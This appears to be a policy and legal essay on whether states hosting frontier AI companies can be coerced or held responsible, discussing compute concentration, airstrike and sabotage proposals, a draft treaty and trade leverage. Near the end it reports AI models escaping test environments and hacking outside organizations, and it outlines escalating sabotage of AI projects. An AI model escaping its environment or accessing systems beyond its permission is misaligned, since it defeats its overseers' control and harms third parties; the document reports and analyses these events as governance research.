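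The United States has far more AI computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

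The five most powerful AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all American. The last column gives each one's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure.

| Site | State | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
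| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |

China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in the same region (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Even so, China clearly hosts frontier AI companies, because its developers get good results from less hardware.

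An AI company can be based in one country and have its computers in another. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between these locations and warn that neither alone shows that a government is in control. The distinction matters little for the biggest American and Chinese developers, which have most of their computers at home, but it matters a great deal for other countries.

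### Who can be threatened, and who can deliver

Pearlman and Atzili found that coercing a host state works only if the state is open to threats and its regime is strong enough to act against the group it hosts. Hosts fall into four kinds, depending on which of these conditions they meet.

| | Can control the group or company | Cannot reliably control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be threatened** | Syria and the PKK in 1998 | Lebanon and Hezbollah |
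| **Can hardly be threatened** | The United States and China, with their AI companies | The same two countries, once someone has published or stolen a model |

Coercion has a good chance only in the top left. Lebanon could be bombed but could not disarm Hezbollah. The United States and China are too strong to coerce, but they could control the AI companies they host. An AI company has no militia, cannot easily hide, and needs a great deal of electricity, so either government could shut down a training run within hours if it had the legal authority and wanted to. The two countries also appear in the bottom right because they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

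In the model of the host's choice, p is the chance that the threatened punishment will follow a refusal. For the United States and China it is tiny, because any country that bombed a data center in either would expect ruinous retaliation. If p is 0.001, q is zero and complying costs the host 30, as in the earlier examples, the punishment would have to exceed 30,000 before the host would comply. The real cost of complying is also very high. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing in 2026 at roughly $670 billion, about 2 percent of the US economy.

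The two governments could threaten each other, for instance with sabotage, but a third country would have little to threaten either with. The Netherlands could in principle withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips, but both rely on the United States for their defense. The United States was the world's most powerful country when it made the threats in 2001, and it is now the main host of frontier AI companies.

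### Countries in between

Several other countries could be threatened and could deliver something, though usually only part of what a coercing state would want.

The United Arab Emirates is the most important case. It and the United States top Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's ranking of the most profitable places to build an AI data center, because projects there move fast. The Emirati government firmly controls the country and could shut down any site. The country is also vulnerable, because it depends on American chips and is within reach of Iran, which the Council on Foreign Relations notes attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day of the war. But closing a data center would stop only the work done there, and an American company could move that work elsewhere.

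Malaysia has large data centers in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, and weaker control over what passes through the country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled AI chips would explain the gap, though trade statistics cannot prove smuggling. A threat might get Malaysia to tighten its customs checks, but Malaysia's promises would be hard to rely on.

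Britain and France could enforce almost any rule on their own soil, and both have nuclear weapons, so other states could put economic pressure on them but could hardly threaten them militarily. They also have less AI development and computing to shut down than the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. France has Mistral, a smaller developer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the whole continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2026, less than the two largest American sites combined, with most of it in the Nordic countries.

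These countries matter more if one of the main hosts slows down. In Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's financial model, a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. New projects might then move abroad, much as bin Laden moved from Sudan to Afghanistan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expected the next developer to need a couple of years if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. They think Washington and Beijing together could get most other hosts to comply. That is plausible for the Emirates or Malaysia, but the United States and China would have to agree first, and nobody else can force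 them to.

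## Proposals to hold states answerable for AI training on their territory

Several people have nonetheless proposed ways to make governments answer for AI training on their soil. The bluntest came in March 2023 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In an essay for TIME magazine, he called on governments to agree to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and track every AI chip sold. Militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

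Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his policy might start. Other readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons on data centers.

He then explained on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted the threat made public well in advance, because he thought both world wars had started partly through unclear warnings. He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent.

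Critics offered a hypothetical in which China gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The United States would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite more ultimatums, and it would have new reasons to speed up its AI work and hide its data centers. The example is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky meant a coalition that had already stopped its own training, but the same problem arises whenever a nuclear power stays outside the coalition.

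Much of this dispute is about how dangerous the data center is. If a strike carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, Yudkowsky would accept that risk, because he thinks a large enough training run would very probably kill everyone. Someone who thought the training run had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would not strike.

### Force that a government can avoid

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argued that such attacks are useless as well as wrong, because other people and companies would continue the work. He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, so only states can enforce it. He wants states to use force predictably, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying the ban.

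In his example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says the United States and China should tell North Korea to shut the data center down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. In the model of the host's choice, this threat would make punishment likely if North Korea refuses (a high p) and very unlikely if it complies (a low q).

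Critics of this essay doubted that p would be high. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs anyway. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil in 1994 in return for promises to respect its borders, and no foreign army came to its defense when Russia broke them. Leaders who believe that the first superintelligence will let its owner win outright may gamble on not being stopped. Others replied that the treaty may have delayed North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining.

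A reader of the 2026 essay objected that states also use force arbitrarily. The history of the harboring doctrine supports this objection, since the United States overthrew the Taliban but paid Pakistan. Force is predictable only if the states using it apply the same rule to host states whose help they need.

### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that states will attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has to fear that the rival will lose control of it, or will keep control and dominate everyone else. The state therefore has a reason to sabotage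 the project, and a rival that expects sabotage has less reason to pursue superintelligence.

The attacks would escalate in steps:

1. Spies learn what a project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data center or its power plant, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
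5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying a data center would protect it from missiles but not from insiders, and construction would take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on what each step means, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors identify the ones that only run consumer services.

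The proposals usually refer to a state's AI project, although they note that powerful corporations are financing the current efforts to build superintelligence. The sabotage they describe would therefore often hit a private company. For the lower steps, it hardly matters whether the government ordered the work, because the attacker disables the dangerous project itself, as a state does when it strikes a group whose host is unwilling or unable to stop it. The last step would make the whole country suffer for what a company did. To justify it, the attacker would have to show that the company's conduct counts as the state's, or at least that the state had a duty to stop it.

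MAIM also sets no standard of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage whenever "any rival" believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk, and a frightened government can be wrong. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. A host that does not know it is being punished cannot comply, so covert sabotage can delay a project without compelling anyone to abandon it. In April 2025 MIRI argued that the framework needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

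A weaker country that would never dare to bomb an American data center might still risk a covert attack, such as hacking it.

### A treaty that makes the host responsible

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement predicts that building superhuman AI with present methods anywhere would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, each government would promise not to train models above a set scale and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A state that allowed a company to do such training would break its own promise, even if the training could not be attributed to the state, much as Iran broke its duty to protect the US embassy in 1979.

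The draft's duty is stricter than the 2002 wording of the harboring doctrine, which covered only hosts that knew about the terrorists. A government can "permit" only what it knows about, but the draft also requires each member to prevent any development of superintelligence within its borders. Read literally, the draft would put a government in breach even if a company had completely deceived it.

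The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the draft. Both versions measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and set the same limits. The paper and the website's *Article IV* differ on who approves medium-sized training runs.

| Computation used | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
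| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Report to an international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and almost two years to reach 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would stop every frontier AI company from training new models at its usual scale. People could keep using existing models. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could visit.

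A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The agreement's Executive Council could also order an inspection, and the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require the government to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware.

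Holding hosts responsible depends heavily on who sits on the council and how it votes. In the paper, its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. Each would still have inspectors watching the other's training runs and would judge for itself whether the other was cheating. On the website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote the United States or China. This is fairer to the rest of the world, but it makes the two main hosts less likely to sign.

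### The draft compared with 2001

Article XII, on Protective Actions, is nearly identical in the paper and on the website. It applies to members and non-members, and to companies as well as governments.

| | United States, 2001 | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The president "determines" who harbored the attackers | "Credible evidence" of banned development, under way or imminent |
| Last resort | Not required by the statute, though the Taliban got an ultimatum | Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies |
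| Target | Al-Qaeda and the government that sheltered it | Chips, facilities and other assets used for banned AI work |
| Regime change | Approved by Bush in the war plan | Forbidden as an aim, as is permanent occupation |
| End of action | No fixed condition | When the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker finds the threat gone |
| Later review | The House rejected mandatory reports every 60 days | The Executive Council reviews every action |

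The draft's approach to proof improves on that of 2001 less than it seems to, because the attacking state would still judge the evidence first. However, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the attacker would have to prove only the size of the training run, not its purpose. Size is much easier to establish because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The presumption is hard on a company with a harmless purpose, though the company could have asked for an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

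The requirement that force be a last resort has a large exception for emergencies. A state that discovered a secret, nearly finished training run could say it had no time for sanctions. Governments would be most tempted to strike in such cases.

The limits on targets and aims are the draft's best features. An attacker must state publicly what would make it stop, and stop when that happens. A government could therefore lose a data center and stay in power, which gives it a reason to comply that the Taliban lacked by October 2001. But a determined government could rebuild, and the only response the draft leaves other states would be to strike again.

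Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. Neither gives much reason to expect that such attacks would stay limited, since the United States overthrew Iraq's government five years after the bombing and was at war with Iran within nine months of the strikes.

Reviewing strikes afterward would do little to restrain the strongest members. In the paper, the council could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker voted to condemn it. On the website, the council would also report its findings to a conference of all members. A strike based on false evidence would be hard to undo. Critics of the 2023 essay imagined a disinformation campaign, like the claims about Iraqi weapons before 2003, that convinced other countries to attack a chip cluster that didn't exist. A hostile AI might run such a campaign. The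 draft's ban on pretexts would help only if somebody could check the evidence in time.

### States that never signed

Unlike the 2001 statute, Article XII lets states strike a host before any harm has happened. Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defense. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model isn't an armed attack. Members could promise each other not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a country that never joined, which could claim a right to defend itself.

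Abecassis, another member of the MIRI team, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition. The comparison makes political sense, since alliances often warn outsiders without asking for their consent. But it doesn't solve the legal problem, because an alliance has no more right to use force than its members do. The UN Security Council could solve it by ordering all states to stop such training, as it ordered them in 2001 to deny terrorists safe haven. Such an order would need the agreement of Russia, Britain and France as well as the United States and China.

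MIRI would rather persuade outsiders to join its proposed agreement. Members would share their supervised computing power and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. They would refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy AI services from them. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still strike it if it resumed banned work. MIRI points to North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea kept its bombs, and Scher and colleagues admit that the sanctions were not enough. They also say that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, so by their own standard the nuclear treaty's record isn't good enough.

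### Training that nobody detects

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell what an AI model is for, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. Others point to the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of people in a banned biological weapons program for years before Western intelligence noticed.

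The argument about a model's uses is weaker against MIRI's draft, which limits the scale of training rather than how people use the resulting model. A large training run needs thousands of chips, which a government would have trouble hiding for long.

The limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a developer could train an equally capable one below the 10²⁴ limit about two years from now. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed might fall 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the leaders, which would shorten the two years to about seven months. Critics add that a country could spread its training over many ordinary servers, which would be much slower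 but harder to detect by satellite.

MIRI proposes banning the research behind these improvements too, and interviewing the people able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. This is the hardest part of the duty for a host to fulfill, because a government can't reliably know what a few researchers are working on, even if it can find a building full of chips. Holding it responsible anyway would punish it for ignorance and incapacity, which Byman once excluded from passive sponsorship.

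Instead of relying on treaties, Dodge and Hochberg would deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people. They cite estimates that this advantage will last five to ten years. But they also report that smugglers allegedly moved chips through Singapore and that Chinese organizations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also struggle to keep chips out of China.

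### Using trade instead of force

In 2023 a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed that an international body certify countries for how well they regulate AI companies. Other states would refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made with their AI. This resembles the Financial Action Task Force's reviews, but with trade penalties built in. Its treatment of outsiders is also easier to defend than Article XII's, because a country that never joined generally has no right to buy another country's chips, although trade agreements might limit import bans.

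Certification could even put some pressure on the United States, whose AI companies want customers abroad. But American companies design most AI chips, so other countries would risk losing more than they could make the United States lose.

So far the U.S. government has decided which countries get advanced chips according to its own interests. President Biden's last chip export rule sorted countries into tiers, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips as leverage. In December 2025 Trump instead announced that Nvidia and other American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the U.S. government got 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). He did not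 ask China to supervise its AI companies in return.

Proposals from 2026 connect trade with safety more directly. Several AI models had broken out of test environments and hacked outside systems, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The United States would slow Chinese AI by restricting chips, preventing Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, and protecting American laboratories' secrets. It would also offer China a deal that required safety tests, limited the use of AI to improve AI, and allowed a joint pause.

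LawAI, a research institute, thinks the two parts undermine each other. If China expects the United States to hold it back permanently, its best chance to catch up is to find better training methods, and agreeing to a slowdown would mean giving that up. It might even consider attacking chip factories in Taiwan. In the model, China would face the same penalty whether or not it complied, so it would gain nothing by complying. LawAI therefore proposes that the United States keep the chip limits as leverage and lift them in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

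This would mean giving up America's lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead and that export controls protect their advantage in computing power, though it would also profit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls deprive American companies of revenue and encourage buyers to develop alternatives. If that happened in China, the United States would lose its lead and its leverage.

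LawAI's exchange would make each government responsible for restraining its own companies without requiring either to admit that hosting them was wrong. Its weak point is enforcement. If China broke the deal, the United States could stop new sales, but China would keep the chips it had already bought. Selling the chips in stages, each after a successful inspection, would preserve more of the American leverage. China would also need protection, since an American company could break the slowdown and China would have no comparable supply to cut off. China's main recourse would be to resume its own training, which would restart the race the deal was meant to slow.

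## Is hosting a frontier AI company comparable to harboring?

Most of these proposals need the consent of the main host states. Without a treaty, a government that wanted to coerce a host today would have to argue from the harboring doctrine itself. No government appears to have done this over an AI company, but the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The company's work gravely endangers people in other states.
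2. The host state knows this.
3. The host could stop the work.
4. Other states have asked it to, and it has refused.
5. Other states may treat a government that knowingly shelters such a danger as its author.
6. They may therefore coerce the host.

The Taliban came close to meeting the first four conditions in September 2001. The conclusion depends on every premise, so a critic needs to refute only one.

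### How grave the danger is

Experts still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The three law professors concede that scientists have no consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which holds that governments should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay could cause irreversible harm.

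The principle gives a host a good reason to regulate its companies, but it gives other states a much weaker reason to use force, because attacking a nuclear power could also cause irreversible harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that leaders who lack concrete evidence of the danger from AI will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but may also lead them to underestimate the risk.

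The evidence is better for dangers short of extinction. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti runs a group that campaigns for a ban, but the NSA has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The premise is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks and still disputed for extinction. A government that can prove only the danger of cyberattacks cannot justify measures that only a danger of extinction would warrant.

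Al-Qaeda's camps did nothing for Americans, whereas people in almost any country that accuses a host state of harboring use American or Chinese AI models at work. This benefit is a good objection to shutting a company down but a poor one to stopping the training of a more dangerous model, because customers could keep the models they already have.

### A lawful business that means no harm

Hosting an AI company differs from harboring al-Qaeda because al-Qaeda trained people to kill, whereas an AI company sells a legal product and does not intend to hurt anyone. Bush justified his treatment of the Taliban by calling them complicit in murder, and a state that hosts an AI company can hardly be an accomplice if nobody has committed a crime.

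But American law already makes some lawful businesses liable for harm they did not intend. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution, because no amount of care removes all the risk. Lawyers call this strict liability. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes extending it to companies that run advanced AI models and to their users, though he admits that courts have traditionally applied it to risks of physical injury and property damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also supports strict liability, but on the grounds that victims cannot prove a company was careless when only the company has access to the evidence.

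Strict liability answers the objection about intent, but it creates an obligation to pay damages, and it doesn't make the town that licensed the blasting an accomplice when a stray rock causes harm. The closest precedent between states is the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a private smelter in Canada damaged farmland in Washington State. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarizes the tribunal's 1941 ruling as holding that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, to cause significant injury in another state.

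The smelter was legal and useful, and nobody meant to harm the farmers, yet Canada had to pay and the tribunal set limits on the fumes. But Canada had agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious harm. A claim like this against an AI host would be much easier to justify than an ultimatum like the one to the Taliban.

### Acting before an attack

No AI company has caused anything comparable to the attacks of 2001. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether China's AI development could give the United States a right of self-defense. They found that this development was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the right would not arise. The same reasoning applies to other countries' claims of self-defense against AI development in the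 United States.

Corn and Jensen think some sabotage might still be lawful, such as secretly corrupting the data that Chinese developers train on. Much depends on the saboteur's purpose, because international law forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Corrupting data in order to dictate China's policy could therefore be illegal even if it involved no force. Sabotage that quietly delays a company's work is easier to defend than sabotage meant to pressure the host government into restraining the company.

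Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. That forecast may be right, but a government could not rely on a norm that does not exist yet. Their argument also concerns states that seek dominance, whereas a host state may only be letting a company make money.

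The best reason to act early is that nobody could repair the worst harm afterward. The Future of Life Institute warns of losses too large for a developer or its insurer to absorb. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) adds that a catastrophe could exceed any single state's capacity to repair it. Threatening to punish the host state afterward is also useless if no one survives to carry out the threat.

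However, any government can say that a danger is too great to wait for, as the Bush administration did when it argued for preventive war in 2002. Tran looks instead to arrangements such as the conventions on nuclear accidents, which make the plant's operator strictly liable, while states may cover losses beyond what insurers will pay. States that host AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund according to the computing power those companies use. This would give the states a reason to restrain the companies, though no fund could compensate for extinction.

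### What the host knows and could stop

The American government knows that many experts are worried. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, which the Trump administration revoked, and in September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. But a host state can know about a warning without knowing that it is correct, since it can read the same research as its accusers and honestly disagree. It has much less room to disagree about a specific finding, such as what Mythos did to the NSA's networks.

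The host's power to act is easier to establish. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and its scaled-back version, Fable 5. This forced Anthropic to disable both models, though it later restored them. Washington can therefore quickly stop a company from offering a model, but it would need other powers to stop the research behind it.

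The argument currently fails most clearly because no government appears to have formally asked the United States or China to halt a particular company's work on the ground that it endangers other countries, so neither appears to have refused such a demand. The Taliban, by contrast, refused repeated U.S. demands to expel bin Laden.

One reason may be that the most influential governments host such companies themselves. China can hardly tell the United States to close OpenAI while promoting DeepSeek itself. A state told to stop while its rival continues has a good reason to refuse, unrelated to sheltering anyone. Its refusal would be much stronger evidence of sheltering if the accuser had already accepted the same limits at home.

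### More than toleration

In one respect, states that host AI companies look worse than many governments that left terrorists alone, because they benefit from the companies and support them. Canada gained nothing from the Tamil fundraisers it tolerated. The United States and China tax their AI companies, license some of what they do, buy from them and promote them abroad. In the podcast *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Stanford researcher Graham Webster explains that in July 2026 Xi Jinping became the first Chinese president to give the keynote speech at China's annual World AI Conference. Webster says China is pitching other countries an open alternative to dependence on American companies.

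Deliberate help of this kind would normally make a government an active sponsor on the scale of complicity. But an active sponsor of terrorism helps a group whose purpose is violence, while AI hosts help businesses whose dangers are a side effect. How much a government contributes to the danger also depends on the kind of help it gives. Buying an AI model to summarize documents contributes little, while providing cheap power for a risky training run contributes directly. If such a run endangers other countries and the host knows it, the host belongs somewhere between a passive and an active sponsor.

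None of this help makes the company's conduct attributable to the state, because the usual legal tests require direction or control. The help matters more as evidence of what the host knew and could have done. A government that has tested a model, bought it and controlled its export cannot say that it did not know what the model could do or had no way to restrain the company. But the same involvement also lets a host supervise its companies. Penalizing involvement as such would be a mistake, because a host that cut its ties to avoid blame would know less about its companies and have less control over them.

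### What rule a host would break today

The most promising rule is the Corfu Channel duty not to knowingly allow one's territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Hacking a foreign government's computers probably violates those rights, but training a model does not, no matter how dangerous the model might be.

Governments disagree about whether the due diligence rule binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a reference page from a cyber defense center associated with NATO, notes that in 2000 the UN General Assembly urged states to eliminate "safe havens" for people who criminally misuse information technology. Israel and some other states regard the duty as a voluntary norm, while Ireland considers it binding and says a breach makes a state responsible. Denmark says states must take "all reasonable measures" against potentially significant harm to others.

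Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* applies this duty of care to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It says states "arguably" have to prevent harm abroad from agents developed on their territory. But states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and agents can behave unpredictably.

Druzin and colleagues go further and derive a duty to regulate AI's extinction risk from the human right to life. If they are right, most hosts are already in breach. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle and that there is no international framework for this danger. Even a clear breach would entitle other states only to remedies short of force, such as a court case or limited countermeasures.

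The newest agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, adds very little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States and China, which host most frontier AI companies, did not sign, so they could not break these promises even if the terms were precise.

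Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His appeal does not bind any host state, but a framework could if it stated what hosts must prevent and the main hosts joined. Other governments could then accuse a host of breaching a specific obligation.

### The unwilling or unable claim

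Some lawyers have asked whether a state could attack an AI threat on foreign soil on the grounds that the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, considers armed groups that use AI weapons, such as a swarm of drones programmed to attack crowds. She worries that states would use this argument mainly against poor countries. Because AI tools are cheap to buy but expensive to defend against, a government that struggles to provide broadband would nearly always be "unable" to stop such a group.

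Terranova would therefore drop "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test and let the victim use force only if the host refuses to act and also refuses adequate help. If that change is not adopted, she would require the victim to show evidence that it could deal with the threat better than the host. Under her main proposal, the victim may still act without consent if it decides that the help the host accepted was not enough, so a host that cooperates fully but fails to stop the threat could face the same strikes as under the current test.

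The claim that a host state is "unwilling or unable" to act is hard to apply to AI companies. It requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and Terranova cites scholars who find that few if any known cyberattacks have been serious enough to count as one. The United States and China are also able to act, so the dispute would be over whether they were willing. But Terranova's requirement to offer the host help first would be useful in cases involving AI companies too. An accuser could share its test results, offer technical experts and propose joint supervision before it called the host unwilling.

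Luo (2026) argues against stretching the law on the use of force to cover hostile AI operations that fall short of force just to close a gap in the rules. He proposes that states instead meet their duty of care through the companies that rent out computing power, which could identify their customers, keep records, report high-risk activity and cut off access where necessary. A host state would then have definite steps to take, and outsiders could check whether it had taken them.

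### Four test cases

The table applies the argument's factual premises to two real disputes and two hypothetical ones.

| Case | Grave danger abroad? | Does the host know? | Could it act? | Has it refused a request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that escaped tests in 2026 | Little harm so far | It does now | Yes | No known request |
| Chinese distillation of American models | Mostly commercial harm | "Likely," according to US agencies | Probably | China denies the charge |
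| A company that moves to escape a ban | Yes, if the ban is justified | Yes, once told | Yes | Yes |
| A company that publishes its model | Depends on the model | Yes, if someone has tested it | Only before publication | No known request |

### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that distributes AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident." According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its models were responsible, and later disclosed that they had breached other services too. Anthropic then said its own models had broken into three outside organizations during tests.

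The harm was small and unintended. The best-known victim was in the same country as the company, so foreign states had little reason to complain. Hugging Face's chief executive said he would not sue for now. Law professors interviewed in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* thought a civil suit was more likely to succeed than a prosecution, which would need to prove at least recklessness.

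One of the professors, Ryan Calo, added that it should not be hard to show that a company could have foreseen the next such incident. The same is true of the host state. Washington might have said in July that it had not expected such an incident, but it could not say so after a second one. Vinh Nguyen, a former American security official, told Hendrix that specialists had expected even the first.

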